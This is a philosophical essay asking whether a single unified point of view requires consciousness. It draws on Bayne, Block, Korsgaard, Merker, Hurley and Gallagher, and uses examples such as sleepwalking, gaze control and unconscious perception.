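# Does a Single Point of View Require Consciousness? Unity, Agency and Coordinated Behaviour Without Awareness

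## What is a single vantage point, and what would it mean for it to require consciousness?

Philosophers have long studied the unity of consciousness, and neuroscientists have taken it up more recently. At any moment a person sees, hears, feels and thinks several things, and these seem to belong together as parts of one experience. Descartes took this as evidence that the mind has no parts and so cannot be material. Kant rejected the argument but gave the same unity a central place in his theory of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001), the subject almost vanished from research early in the twentieth century and came back in the century's last third, with new commentaries on Kant and new work on personal identity.

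A single vantage point, or single point of view, is one perspective, with one origin in space and time, from which a system represents its surroundings and selects its actions. The definition leaves open whether the perspective is conscious. A person has this practical sort of unity because they perceive from one place, at one time, and act as one agent. Whether such unity depends on consciousness matters for cases such as sleepwalking and some epileptic seizures, in which people do organised things while apparently unaware of them. Neurologists call such an episode an automatism.

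### Four unities in one act

A woman is telling a friend about a train journey when the cup of tea on the arm of her chair starts to slide. Her hand goes out and catches it, and her sentence breaks off.

Her brain may represent colour and shape in different areas, yet she sees one white, round, falling cup, and she doesn't see the white as belonging to her friend's sleeve. Psychologists call this combining of separately processed information binding. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, call the result objectual unity, meaning that her experiences of whiteness and roundness are directed at a single object. Her experience of sound can be directed at that object too, but it isn't always. If an echo made the scrape of the saucer seem to come from behind her, she would see the cup and hear the cup, but nothing in her experience would connect the two.

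She also sees the cup as below her elbow, nearer than her friend and within reach of her right hand. This is spatial unity, in which experiences present their objects as parts of one space. Bayne's *The Phenomenal Field* (2010), the opening chapter of a book on the unity of consciousness, credits Kant with stressing that we experience objects as spatially related to each other and to ourselves. An object's relation to the perceiver gives a vantage point its origin and matters most for catching things.

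Her jolt of alarm has no obvious location, so spatial unity can't be what joins it to the sight of the cup. Yet she sees the cup fall while feeling alarmed and hearing her own voice trail off, and there is something it is like to have all these experiences at once. This is phenomenal unity. Hurley (1994) used a very similar example, seeing another person's face while hearing one's own voice in conversation, to ask what makes some simultaneous mental states belong together in one consciousness when others belong to separate ones.

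Agential unity concerns what she does. Her hand, voice and balance all serve one goal, and she can adjust what she is doing in light of her other beliefs and desires. If her friend shouts that the tea is scalding, she may pull her hand back. Bayne (2024), in *Against Unconscious Volition*, treats this openness to correction as the mark of something the agent herself does. Someone who reaches for a doughnut after resolving not to will still stop on hearing that it is poisoned, because the rest of what they know can still affect the action. Bayne borrows Ian Phillips's term "central coordinating agency" for this kind of control, in which an agent can weigh information against all of her beliefs, intentions and goals. Shea's account of what an agent is, in *Representation and Agency*, similarly includes mechanisms that keep behaviour coherent.

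A single vantage point, as defined above, clearly involves spatial unity centred on the system itself and the selection of actions from that centre. It is an open question whether it also involves phenomenal unity. Some authors settle the question by definition. In *The Phenomenal Field*, for example, only phenomenal consciousness brings a point of view with it, so an unconscious point of view is a contradiction in terms and no sleepwalker could be an example of one.

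### Experience and access

The word "consciousness" has at least two senses, which Block (1994) distinguishes in *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness*. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A mental state counts as phenomenally conscious if having it feels some way to the person, or, in the usual phrase, if there is "something it is like" to have it. Block doubts that anyone can define it without circularity, and instead gives examples such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. A state is access conscious when its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block included the word "rational" to exclude cases where people can only guess correctly about something they deny seeing. Speech is the least important of these uses, since Block wants chimpanzees to count as having access consciousness.

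The woman's sight of the cup is conscious in both ways, as most ordinary perception is. Because experience and access usually occur together, it is easy to attribute the effects of one to the other. Suppose a researcher finds that patients who have no experience of an object also can't reason about it, and concludes that the function of experience is to make reasoning possible. These patients also lack access, which is enough to explain why they can't reason about the object. Block allows that the missing experience may have caused the missing access. The fallacy is to move from an obvious function of access to a far less obvious function of experience without arguing for the step.

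Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, denied that Block's cases show phenomenal consciousness without access consciousness, or the reverse, and thought that on some not implausible readings both terms refer to the same psychological phenomenon. Anyone who agrees will see little wrong with the inference Block criticises.

The same distinction applies to unity. For Bayne and Chalmers, two states are access-unified when the conjunction of their contents is available for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. Two states are phenomenally unified when there is something it is like to have both together, and this joint experience includes, or "subsumes", what it is like to have each. If everything a person experiences at a moment is unified in this way, it forms a total phenomenal state, which captures what it is like to be that person then. Bayne and Chalmers's unity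 thesis is that, necessarily, any set of phenomenal states that a subject has at one time is phenomenally unified.

Someone who sees a cup and feels alarm is in the combined state of seeing the cup and feeling alarm, but it is a further claim that there is something it is like to be in that state. In later work, Hurley considered whether two experiences could each be unified with a third but not with each other. The person would then have all three experiences but no single experience that includes them all.

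Bayne and Chalmers think access unity breaks down fairly easily. Suppose two contents can reach reasoning only through a channel of limited capacity, and each nearly fills it. The person can then use either one but not both at once. Bayne and Chalmers see no reason to conclude that her experience has split, since there may still be something it is like to take in the whole scene even if she can report only part of it at a time.

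Other philosophers think access unity is enough. On their view, when people notice the unity of experience, they notice only that features belong to objects and that objects share a space. Any other effects of unity come from making contents available to the same systems for reasoning and action, and an additional felt togetherness explains nothing. Introspection gives this view some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Christopher Hill's complaint that, however hard he tries, he can't find one experience that encompasses all the others. It also raises the worry that if "unified" means "part of one larger experience", the account needs to say what counts as one larger experience. The usual answer appeals to an intuitive grasp of the phenomenal field, which is very close to the thing that needed explaining. *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis*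 (2020) makes a related argument that every plausible definition of "subject" makes the thesis trivially true.

These objections seem strong enough that we can't simply assume phenomenal unity is the basis of coordinated action. But the definition is still usable, because even people who think access alone explains coordinated action can ask whether a given sleepwalker is having any experience.

### Three claims that people run together

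The thought that one point of view requires consciousness usually contains three claims:

- **(A)** Coherent action needs a single perspective.
- **(B)** A single perspective needs consciousness.
- **(C)** Behaviour without consciousness must therefore be fragmentary or rigid.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject another. A robotics engineer might think a machine has to steer from one frame of reference (A) but that doing so doesn't require experience (so not B). Another person might think experience always comes with a perspective, but that an ant colony acts coherently without one (so not A).

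A and B together imply that there is no coherent action without consciousness. This directly supports "fragmentary" in C, but it supports "rigid" only if "coherent" means something demanding, such as being guided by a central coordinating agency. A well-drilled routine can be coherent and still fail to adapt when circumstances change. So evidence that unconscious behaviour is rigid would fit C without showing that the perspective behind the behaviour had gone. A clear case of flexible, coordinated behaviour without any consciousness would refute C and mean that A or B is false, but it wouldn't show which.

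"Without consciousness" is also ambiguous. It can describe a person who has no experience at all, or an awake person who does not experience some particular thing. When the woman's fingers close on the cup, visual information that she does not experience may well shape her grip. Bayne's *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis* (2010) points out that such a person normally also perceives the cup consciously, and that her conscious perception and intentions set the goal that the unconscious processing serves. Unconscious control inside a conscious person is therefore weak evidence against B, which concerns whole perspectives. Cases where the whole person may lack experience bear on B much more directly, but in these cases it is hardest to establish that experience is absent.

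### Three senses of "requires"

A conceptual requirement holds because of what the words mean, as being a widow requires having been married. If a point of view just is something it is like something to occupy, B is true in this sense, and experiments are beside the point. (Whether it's a good definition is another matter.)

A metaphysical requirement holds in every possible case, though the meanings of the words need not reveal it. The standard example is water and H₂O. The meaning of the word "water" doesn't reveal its chemical composition, but on the usual view nothing could be water without being H₂O. B in this sense implies that no creature, however built, could have a single perspective without having experience.

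A causal requirement is much weaker. It would mean that the processes that produce a single perspective in brains like ours depend on experience, though other kinds of system might produce one without it. Block's example is a computer that runs on water and stops when drained. An electrical computer could have the same organisation without any water, but that wouldn't show that the water in the first machine did nothing. Bayne makes a similar point about volition, the mental event that starts and guides an action. Even if volitions can in principle be either conscious or unconscious, some cognitive architectures might allow only conscious ones and others only unconscious ones.

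Authors differ on how strong a necessity they claim. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that a subject with no total experience is impossible, perhaps incoherent. Seven years later, *The Phenomenal Field* is much more cautious about the same thesis. It says only that there is no good reason to think human consciousness has ever actually divided. It disclaims conceptual and metaphysical necessity, and doesn't even claim that the thesis is a law of nature.

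One confirmed human being with a single perspective and no experience would refute B in all these senses, because whatever holds in every possible case holds in human brains. Failure to find such a person supports at most the causal reading. Even that support is indirect, since a seizure or a drug may stop both experience and coordination without either loss causing the other.

### How anyone can tell that a person was unconscious

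To test C, researchers need people who were behaving while not conscious. They usually infer the absence of consciousness from one of four things: the person didn't respond, didn't report anything at the time, remembered nothing later, or had a pattern of brain activity associated with unconsciousness.

A person may fail to respond to a command for many reasons. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review of how anaesthetics work, lists what a response requires: perceiving the command, being sufficiently aroused, selecting an action, and having a working route to the muscles. A drug that paralyses the muscles removes only the last. Responsiveness also differs from connected consciousness, which is experience of the external surroundings. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* explains that experience, connectedness and responsiveness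 need not occur together. A dreamer, for example, may have vivid experiences while unaware of anything in the room.

Reports made at the time can also miss conscious experiences, because a conscious person may be distracted, too young to describe an experience, or unsure whether something faint counts as one. *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis* therefore argues that intentional action is also good evidence of consciousness, even without a report, and treats it as sufficient evidence but not as a necessary condition. That is reasonable for lions and infants, but it complicates testing C. If purposeful, well-integrated behaviour is evidence of consciousness, then the better a sleepwalker copes, the more likely she is to count as conscious, and C becomes very hard to refute. If only reports count, C becomes much easier to refute, possibly too easy. Much of the disagreement over particular cases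 results from this choice of evidence.

Brain measures don't easily solve this problem, because it is hard to check whether they are accurate. A good measure would be sensitive (it would detect nearly everyone who is conscious) and specific (it would rarely pick out anyone who isn't). But as Bayne, Seth and colleagues point out in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, there is no independent way of knowing who is conscious, and if there were, nobody would need the test. Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022), in *Are we really unconscious in “unconscious” states?*, describe the circular reasoning that results. Researchers assume that deep sleep and general anaesthesia are unconscious states, look for what the brain does in both, and may then treat what they find as a marker of unconsciousness.

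Bayne and colleagues propose starting with people whose consciousness nobody disputes and moving on to less certain cases, checking several tests against one another and revising each as the theory improves. Thermometers developed in roughly this way. People first relied on what felt hot to develop them, and eventually used them to correct those judgements. The approach depends on consciousness having one underlying nature, as heat turned out to have, so that the tests can converge.

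Memory is the commonest source of evidence about automatisms, since the usual witness is the person, afterwards. Guo, Cheng and Yi (2026), in *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia*, separate two steps that this evidence blurs. The depth of anaesthesia determines whether a patient has an experience during surgery. Whether the patient stores it and can retrieve it is another process, which a drug can block separately. From the outside the possibilities look like this:

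| | Person later seems to remember something | Person later remembers nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Experience occurred** | "I remember it" (true memory) | "I remember nothing" (forgotten) |
| **No experience occurred** | "I remember it" (false memory) | "I remember nothing" (nothing to remember) |

The reports within each column are identical. The right-hand column is the main problem for automatisms, but the left-hand one also matters, because people who have just woken from sleep or anaesthesia tend to confabulate, sincerely describing things that did not happen.

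How strongly a report of "I remember nothing" suggests that a person was unconscious depends on how likely she would be to remember an experience from that state. Let *p* be the probability, before any report, that she was having experiences, and *r* the probability that she would remember them if so. Ignoring false memories, the probability that she was conscious, given that she remembers nothing, is *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*). If *p* is 50% and *r* is 90%, the report lowers the probability that she was conscious to about 9%. If *r* is 10%, the probability falls only to about 47%.

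Researchers can raise *r* by asking during the episode or immediately after it, but asking may change the state they want to know about. The philosopher David Armstrong described a long-distance truck driver who "comes to" and can't recall the last stretch of road. Bayne suggests that the driver may have been aware of the driving all along, at the margins of consciousness, but kept little long-term memory of it. Questioning the driver at the wheel wouldn't settle the matter, because the question would draw attention to the road.

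## Why might acting require a single point of view?

Sleepwalkers and people having seizures are relevant to whether a point of view requires consciousness only if they have a point of view. The usual reason for thinking they do is claim A, that coherent action requires one. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for something like A from very different starting points.

### One body

Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, a 1989 reply to the philosopher Derek Parfit, starts from the body. Parfit had argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, and that there is only a brain, a body and a series of connected mental events. Korsgaard grants this for the sake of argument and asks why anyone counts as one person even at a single moment. Someone reading an article may also be tapping her foot, feeling thirsty and harbouring several incompatible ambitions.

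Korsgaard argues that a person has to act, and has only one body to act with. If the two halves of her brain disagree about what to do, and each sends its own orders to her limbs without trying to settle the disagreement, the orders contradict each other and neither half gets anything done. The halves have to reach a decision somehow.

Korsgaard adds that when a person deliberates, it seems to her as if she were something over and above her desires, choosing between them for reasons. Someone who wants both to stay in bed and to catch a train may in fact do whatever she wants more strongly, but she can't deliberate by waiting to see which desire moves her to act. She may count a desire's strength as a reason, but she still sees herself as making the choice. To choose this way, she needs a principle or way of choosing that she regards as her own, and having one unifies her.

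Acting from a single point of view doesn't require an extra entity behind a person's desires. Korsgaard explains why by comparing a person to a state. She uses "nation" to mean a group of people with a shared history and traditions. They become a state when they adopt a way of resolving conflicts and making plans, and treat certain people's decisions as everyone's. The state can act even though it isn't a further thing underneath the citizens. On this view, agents come in different sizes, and the human body is the basic agent only because of the technology people have now.

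Korsgaard treats the unity of consciousness as an instance of the unity of agency, reversing the natural explanation that a person acts as one because her experiences already belong to one subject. On her account, consciousness is a feature of activities such as looking, noticing, thinking and moving voluntarily, not a prior state that makes them possible. An animal stalking her prey is aware of the smell and the grass but need not be aware that she is stalking. The unity of consciousness, she argues, is the ability to coordinate such activities, and it seems like a single lit-up place only because people rarely notice any difficulty in coordinating them. Coordination does not need a common subject, because communication is enough. For example, in people whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, if the left hemisphere turns the neck to look at something, the right one feels the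 tug and looks too.

Having one body doesn't by itself require a person to have a single point of view. She can hum, steer a car and scratch her ear at the same time because these movements don't compete. When movements do compete, the body needs only some way to select one. A coin toss would do, and so would a process in which the strongest impulse always won, and neither involves a perspective from which anyone weighs the options. Korsgaard bases the need for such a perspective on deliberation, and she says she is describing how choice appears to the chooser, whatever is happening causally. Her argument therefore works best for creatures that deliberate, and it's much less clear that it applies to a frog or a sleepwalker.

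In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard put more weight on the chooser. She argued that someone who identified only with her passing desires would be a mere heap of impulses, so an agent has to identify with a principle. Garnett doubts this in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of the book. A person might instead identify with a desire about her desires, such as a wish to be moved by her kinder impulses. Korsgaard could object that this wish is only one more force inside the person, who could step back from it and question it. But the person could also step back from a principle, and then from whatever made her prefer it. Korsgaard answers this regress by claiming that some principles are constitutive of acting (nobody can act without trying to follow them), but her argument was meant to establish this. In practice, as Garnett says, most people stop reflecting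 when they have to act, and they act on whatever they then identify with.

Garnett also finds two meanings of "unified" in the book. An agent might be unified because she has a procedure by which one part of her speaks for the whole, or because that procedure is a good one that keeps her from working against herself. Korsgaard illustrates disunity with Jeremy, a student who leaves his desk for some fresh air, goes into a shop for a book, meets a friend before he finds it, follows the friend to a bar and goes home with a headache before his beer arrives. Garnett replies that Jeremy does have a procedure, doing whatever he most wants at the time, and follows it perfectly. A much more principled person could have the same evening with bad enough luck. Unity in the second sense may be like cleverness or agility, a good quality that many agents lack.

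I think Garnett is right, and the comparison with states can't supply the missing argument, because an analogy isn't independent support. Having one body requires some way of settling conflicts between movements, but it doesn't require the person's projects to fit together or anyone inside to survey them all.

### Steering a moving body

Acting also involves settling conflicts quickly and sensibly, which provides a more specific case for a single perspective. Whenever an animal turns its head, the image of its surroundings sweeps across its eyes, and the animal has to distinguish this from a real change, such as something coming towards it. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in 2005 that consciousness arose as a solution to problems of this kind, which mobile animals face in deciding what to do. *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* (Merker, 2013) proposes how a brain could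 solve them.

The neocortex has about 20 billion neurons, but they can influence behaviour only through about 100,000 motor neurons, the cells that drive the muscles. Merker also thinks the cortex works with probabilities, which don't settle what is actually there. The brain therefore has to extract, somewhere on the way to the muscles, one "global best estimate" of the animal's surroundings, motives and movements. Merker calls the mechanism that holds this estimate a neural reality model, and suggests it lies below the cortex. It wouldn't need to be large. About 164,000 picture elements are enough to represent everything one eye sees, in monochrome and at full sharpness, so a few million neurons could, by rough extrapolation, hold the contributions of all the senses.

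The model has a centre, and a procedure dating back to the nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering can locate it for vision. A person fixes her eyes on several places in turn, and the experimenter lines up pins along each line of sight. When extended backwards, the lines meet at a single point about 4–5 cm behind the bridge of the nose. This point is the origin of the coordinate system in which things look near or far and left or right.

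Suppose a woman is looking straight ahead and there is a cup 30° to her right. On a map centred on her head, with straight ahead as zero, the cup is at 30° right. To look at it, she must turn her gaze 30° to the right, so the angle on the map can serve directly as the movement command.

If she used a map of the room, she would need several extra calculations. Suppose she is 2 m from the west wall and 1 m from the south wall, facing north, and the cup is 3 m from the west wall and 2.73 m from the south wall. She would have to subtract her position from the cup's (leaving 1 m east and 1.73 m north), take the arctangent of 1/1.73 to get a bearing of 30°, and then subtract the direction she is facing, here zero. She would have to repeat this after every step she took.

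The size of the turn also tells her what has really moved. When her gaze turns 30° to the right, anything stationary should shift 30° to the left relative to her gaze. If she adds the 30° back, only movement in the world remains:

| | Before the turn | After the turn | Shift | Shift with 30° added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cup** | 30° right | straight ahead | 30° left | none |
| **Lamp** | 10° left | 40° left | 30° left | none |
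| **Moth** | 20° right | 5° left | 25° left | 5° right |

Only the moth has moved. (The figures ignore the few centimetres between the origin and the points around which the eyes and head actually rotate, which matter mainly for very near objects.)

There is some evidence that people make a correction like this from the command to move, even when no movement follows. *Unity and Objectivity* (Hurley, 1994) mentions people with paralysed eye muscles. When they try to glance to the right, the world appears to jump to the right, although the image on the eye hasn't moved. A correction that added 30° to a shift of zero would produce this effect.

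The animal also has to choose where to look next. Merker assigns this choice to the superior colliculus, a structure in the roof of the midbrain. In cats, more than 40 nuclei below the cortex and more than 25 areas of the cortex send signals there, and Merker proposes that these signals compete until one location prevails. That location can differ from the location of the stimulus. When Merker filmed hamsters as a dark shape swept silently overhead, they turned straight to an escape route they knew and ran, without first turning towards the shape. After Merker cut the descending connections of the colliculus, the hamsters stopped doing this.

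The ratio of 200,000 to one shows only that the brain has to condense a great deal of information. Several separate estimates, each feeding its own muscles, would condense it too. The competition for gaze is better evidence for claim A, because an animal has only one set of eyes and one head to turn. It uses them both to check a possible threat and to look at the food in front of it, so something has to weigh one against the other.

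Merker also limits the claim in two ways. The simple geometry applies only to movements that orient the animal, while skilled hand and finger movements rely largely on different pathways. The colliculus specifies where gaze should land but not how it gets there. Circuits further downstream determine whether the eyes turn 20° and the head 10°, or the reverse.

### What makes several experiences one person's?

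Unlike Merker, who begins with action and arrives at experience, Hurley began with experience. Georg Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century physicist, objected that Descartes was entitled to say only that thinking was going on, not "I think". Hurley builds on the philosopher Bernard Williams's reply to this objection.

Suppose there is a thought that it's raining and, at the same time, a thought that the shop is shut. It doesn't follow that there is a thought that it's raining and the shop is shut, because Ann might have one thought and Ben the other. Something more than the fact that thinking is going on must determine whether the two thoughts are together, since that fact holds either way.

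Adding more content to thoughts doesn't settle whether the same person is thinking them. Suppose each thought begins with "I am thinking that". The thoughts "I am thinking that it's raining" and "I am thinking that the shop is shut" could still belong to different people. Adding names doesn't help, because two people could both be called Susan Hurley and each could believe she was the only one. Ward gives another version of the argument in *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*. If a perception of a pencil and a perception of red need something to unite them, adding a third state whose content is that they belong together leaves three states to unite. Hurley calls this the "just more content" argument.

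Consistency only sometimes helps us decide whether experiences belong to the same consciousness. If one experience presents a light as red and another presents the same light as green, we have a reason to assign them to different consciousnesses. But two strangers can have consistent or even exactly similar experiences without sharing a consciousness. Hurley concludes that something objective, outside the contents of consciousness, has to determine which experiences go together. In 1994 she left open what this is, though it might be a person, a body or some fact about the brain.

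Hurley accepts, for the sake of argument, the reply that no general principle is needed because in each case there either is or isn't an awareness of both things together. The three-experience case mentioned earlier is still possible, with, for example, red and cold each joined to a sound but not to each other. Nothing in the experiences would distinguish this from a case with two exactly similar experiences of the sound, one joined to the red and the other to the cold. If there is a fact about whether the sound-experience occurs once or twice, it must be an objective one. A defender of self-contained consciousness can deny that there is any such fact, but then it is indeterminate how many experiences there are.

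Lockwood's *Issues of Unity and Objectivity* (1994) replies to Hurley in the same British Academy volume. Lockwood has "no major quarrel" with this reasoning but thinks Hurley's starting principle is too strong. If having two thoughts in one consciousness means also having their conjunction, then the conjunction and either thought should produce a further conjunction, and so on forever. Hurley accepts in a note that her principle may be stronger than she needs. Lockwood's more substantial objection is to where Hurley looks for the objective factor. She allows that signals passing outside the body could help to unify a consciousness if someone had relied on them since birth. Lockwood thinks the basis of unity should lie wherever the basis of consciousness lies, which is presumably in the brain. Otherwise, he says, twins joined close to the head might come to share a consciousness, which he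 finds absurd, though he admits that another philosopher could accept it.

Hurley's book *Consciousness in Action* (1998), as Ward reconstructs it, ties having a perspective to action. On this view, having a perspective partly means that what you perceive depends on what you do and that you keep track of that dependence, as the woman does when she allows for her own turn. A perception belongs to your perspective only if you can use its content to form an intention, such as to eat the cake you see on the table. This condition is weaker than Kant's and includes most animals, which Kant would probably exclude because he required that a person be able to attach "I think" to each of her representations.

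Hurley suggests two objective conditions for unity, which may be jointly sufficient. The states have to depend on one shared causal loop, running from movement to sensation and back, and they have to be reasonably coherent with one another. She thinks nothing could be a perceiver without being an agent, or an agent without being a perceiver. She also warns against inferring the features of a point of view directly from the machinery that supports it, so a single loop in the brain wouldn't by itself show a single perspective.

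I find the "just more content" argument convincing, but it doesn't show that the objective factor has to involve action. A shared brain would stop the regress just as well. To show that action is needed, Hurley must also claim that a perception which couldn't inform anyone's intentions would be nothing to anyone. A paralysed patient isn't a counterexample, since she can still form intentions, but a rooted creature that had watched the weather all its life and never intended anything would be a harder case. Ward thinks a unified perspective without agency is unintelligible. A reviewer of Ward's paper suggested a more modest reading of Hurley, in which agency is only the best explanation of unity. That reading seems easier to defend, and it allows that the rooted creature could exist.

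### One point or one space?

Gallagher (2025), in *Why a perceptual zero-point amounts to nothing*, denies that perspectives have a single origin. The term "zero-point" comes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. He held that the body carries the point from which everything else is near or far, above or below. Gallagher looks for such a point in the brain, in geometry and in experience, and thinks it is an abstraction in every case.

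Gallagher considers the superior colliculus as a possible location for the origin of the point of view, but it comes as a pair, and each half maps the opposite side of the visual field. This doesn't seem a serious problem for Merker, who treats the origin as implicit in the model and doesn't look for a single cell or spot. The two halves could share one coordinate system, as a map spread over two pages of an atlas can share one grid.

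The evidence from experience is more mixed. Franco Bertossa and colleagues (2008) interviewed people about where their perceiving "I" was, and 83% placed it in the head, midway behind the eyes. Gallagher points out that the interviewer first asked where things were in relation to "you", then switched to asking about "the I", as if it were an object to find. When one person answered that his "I" coincided with his whole body, the interviewer asked him to explain himself. When Adrian Alsmith and Matthew Longo asked people to direct a pointer at themselves, most chose either the upper face or the upper torso, depending on which the pointer reached first.

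Gallagher's best evidence comes from action. Someone about to catch and punt a football needs to know where the ball is in relation to her eyes, hands and kicking foot. Following the philosopher José Bermúdez, Gallagher adds that she also has to keep track of where her limbs are in relation to each other and which way is up. Some of this spatial information has no point of origin. My hand isn't closer to me than my foot, in the way that one book can be closer to me than another.

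Action may still require a common space. In a one-dimensional version of the punter's problem, suppose the ball is 60 cm in front of her eyes, her hand 40 cm and her foot 10 cm. The ball is then 20 cm beyond her hand and 50 cm beyond her foot. She could also work out the distance from hand to ball by way of the foot, since the hand is 30 cm beyond the foot and 50 minus 30 is 20. As long as all these conversions agree, she can measure positions from her eyes, hand or foot and make the same movements. If they disagree, she will probably miss the ball.

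If Gallagher is right about the many frames of reference, coordination needs one consistent space but does not require all positions to be measured from the same origin. The head is a convenient origin because gaze usually leads movement. Merker notes that the arm and fingers follow the eyes as if on elastic bands.

### Control without a centre

Some coordination may not even need a common space. If each leg of a six-legged animal had its own controller, which never lifted the leg while a neighbouring leg was in the air, the legs would keep out of each other's way although nothing in the animal represented the whole gait. Biologists explain much of insect walking by local rules like this. Korsgaard's example of the tug on the neck works similarly, as does Gallagher's example of two people easing a bookcase through a doorway, each adjusting to the other's movements. Even in Merker's account,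 no central plan fixes how much the eyes and head each turn.

Separate control may also be more common in ordinary people than it seems. *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?* (Marcel, 1994), another reply to Hurley, describes an experiment with ten of them. A very faint light either did or didn't come on, and they had to report immediately whether they had seen it, by winking, pressing a button and saying yes or no. On some trials they pressed the button to report a light but said no aloud, and they didn't notice the contradiction unless they could take their time responding.

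A slip of the finger or tongue doesn't easily explain this. When Marcel asked the same people to guess, the accuracy of all three kinds of response rose to roughly the same level. Marcel suggests that the different responses have different access to one underlying experience. Whatever the explanation, the same body gave two incompatible answers without the paralysis Korsgaard describes, because moving a finger doesn't interfere with speaking.

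Local rules are less useful when the whole body has to commit to one action. Suppose there is a hawk overhead and a burrow on each side of the animal. The rule about lifting legs keeps the animal from tripping but doesn't choose a burrow. If the left legs head for one burrow and the right legs for the other, the animal stays where it is, as in Korsgaard's example. The controllers could exchange signals until they settled on one burrow, but this takes time. Merker argues for a hub partly because short connections within a compact structure can resolve a conflict much faster than signals between distant parts of the cortex, and they allow a late warning from the senses to override a plan.

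Lesion studies give this some support. Monkeys and tree shrews with damage to the superior colliculus stare vacantly and are hard to distract, and Merker thinks they have lost rapid selection rather than the ability to move their eyes. In one influential group of monkeys, however, the damage extended into neighbouring tissue, which makes the evidence less clear.

This makes a central hub a good solution for brains like ours, but that is a causal claim and doesn't show that every possible agent needs one. Heading for one burrow also doesn't require a complete picture of the surroundings, since the legs only have to move in the same direction.

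### From a perspective to a conscious perspective

Claim A, that acting requires a single point of view, has qualified support. An animal has only one body, so it must resolve conflicts over what to do, and a fast-moving animal resolves them better with a shared estimate of where things are. Claim B, that a single perspective needs consciousness, is a separate claim. Each of the three authors comes close to it, but none argues for it.

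Korsgaard makes it true more or less by definition that agents are conscious. If being conscious means being able to look, notice and move voluntarily, then a sleepwalker who is really looking for her keys is conscious, and no experiment could find an agent who isn't. But consciousness in this sense is a set of abilities, much closer to access consciousness than to experience, so it remains open whether the sleepwalker experiences anything.

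Merker proposes that the brain's best estimate fills our consciousness. That might be true, but the argument from steering doesn't establish it. A system would make the same corrections for the cup, the lamp and the moth with or without experience, so the need for those corrections can't explain why we also have experience.

Hurley argues that a unified conscious perspective requires the capacity to act. B would need the converse, that whatever acts from a single perspective is conscious. This does not follow from Hurley's claim, just as the fact that everything that burns contains fuel does not imply that everything containing fuel is on fire.

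## Could a unified agent have a point of view with no experience in it?

Bayne directly defends Claim B, that a single perspective needs consciousness, by arguing that there can be no unconscious volitions. These would be mental events that start and guide an action although there is nothing it is like for the agent to have them. His conclusion is about volition, but it bears closely on perspectives because having a single perspective includes selecting actions. If selecting an action always takes a volition, anything with a single perspective has some experience.

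### Bayne's master argument

Bayne's "master argument" has three premises:

1. Volition belongs to the whole agent, not to one of her parts.
2. Whatever belongs to the whole agent must be able to contribute to central coordinating agency.
3. Only conscious representations can contribute to central coordinating agency.

It follows that no volition can be unconscious.

Premise 1 relies on a distinction between what a person does and what goes on inside her. When a woman decides to walk along a beach, her visual and motor systems work out how to place her feet between the boulders. The decision is hers in a way that the calculations aren't. Bayne thinks it is self-evident that volitions, like the decision, are things a person does, but he uses the word narrowly. In anarchic hand syndrome, a patient's hand grasps things against her wishes, and Bayne denies that the grasping comes from a volition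 because her beliefs and intentions have no influence on it. Someone who uses "volition" for anything that starts and guides a movement will reject premise 1. But this disagreement is mostly about a word, since Bayne could limit the argument to volitions that the rest of the agent can influence.

Premise 2 needs a test for what belongs to the whole agent. Using the familiar test of consciousness would assume the conclusion, so Bayne uses availability to central coordinating agency, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Tyler Burge. According to Phillips and Block (2016), in *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Burge treats availability as the paradigm of belonging to the individual and denies that belonging to the individual requires consciousness. Phillips treats availability as the best evidence of belonging, while Bayne makes the stronger claim that it is required. Fever is good evidence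 of an infection, but people have infections without fever. Similarly, a man's resentment may colour everything he says and still seem to be his, even if he can't weigh it against anything else.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Bayne begins with perception. Unconscious sensory information can speed up or slow down a person's thinking, but he holds that it must become consciously accessible before it makes rational contact with her judgements, intentions and desires. He then extends the point to volition, borrowing Block's phrase that experience seems to "grease the wheels" of access.

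Some experimental evidence supports the part about perception. Larry Jacoby and colleagues showed people a word such as "reason", then the stem "rea–", and asked them to complete the stem with any word except the one they had just seen. People who saw the word clearly mostly managed this. When the experimenters masked the word or flashed it very briefly, people reported seeing nothing and tended to write "reason". Information about the word influenced which word came to mind, but people didn't use it to carry out their intention to avoid that word.

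In *Consciousness and its function*, Rosenthal (2008) replies that these people believed they had seen no word, so as far as they knew they were following the instruction. He correctly concludes that the experiment doesn't show that volitions must be conscious. But Bayne's first step concerns only perceptual information, and the result supports that step.

This result falls well short of establishing premise 3. Block's warning applies here, because the people who missed the word lacked both access to it and experience of it. If "conscious" means access conscious, premise 3 is close to a tautology. Bayne recognises this and says that he means experience. But the evidence shows at most that access and experience go together in human beings. Experience could help without being necessary, and Bayne needs it to be necessary, because he concludes that unconscious volitions are impossible in any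 creature.

### How much contact is enough?

Critics can also look for unconscious information that does contribute to central coordinating agency, but Phillips, in *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*, raises a difficulty for any proposed example. People who deny seeing something but guess correctly about it may have seen it faintly and been too cautious to say so. If they can't guess correctly, any remaining effect on their behaviour may be attributable to part of their visual system rather than to them.

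Shepherd and Mylopoulos, in *Unconscious Perception and Central Coordinating Agency*, reply that the second explanation relies on a vague idea of availability. They propose that a representation is available if the agent can use it for guidance. This means that it contributes to her control of what she is doing, partly because it is coherently sensitive to her intentions and the other states involved in that control, or because those states are sensitive to it.

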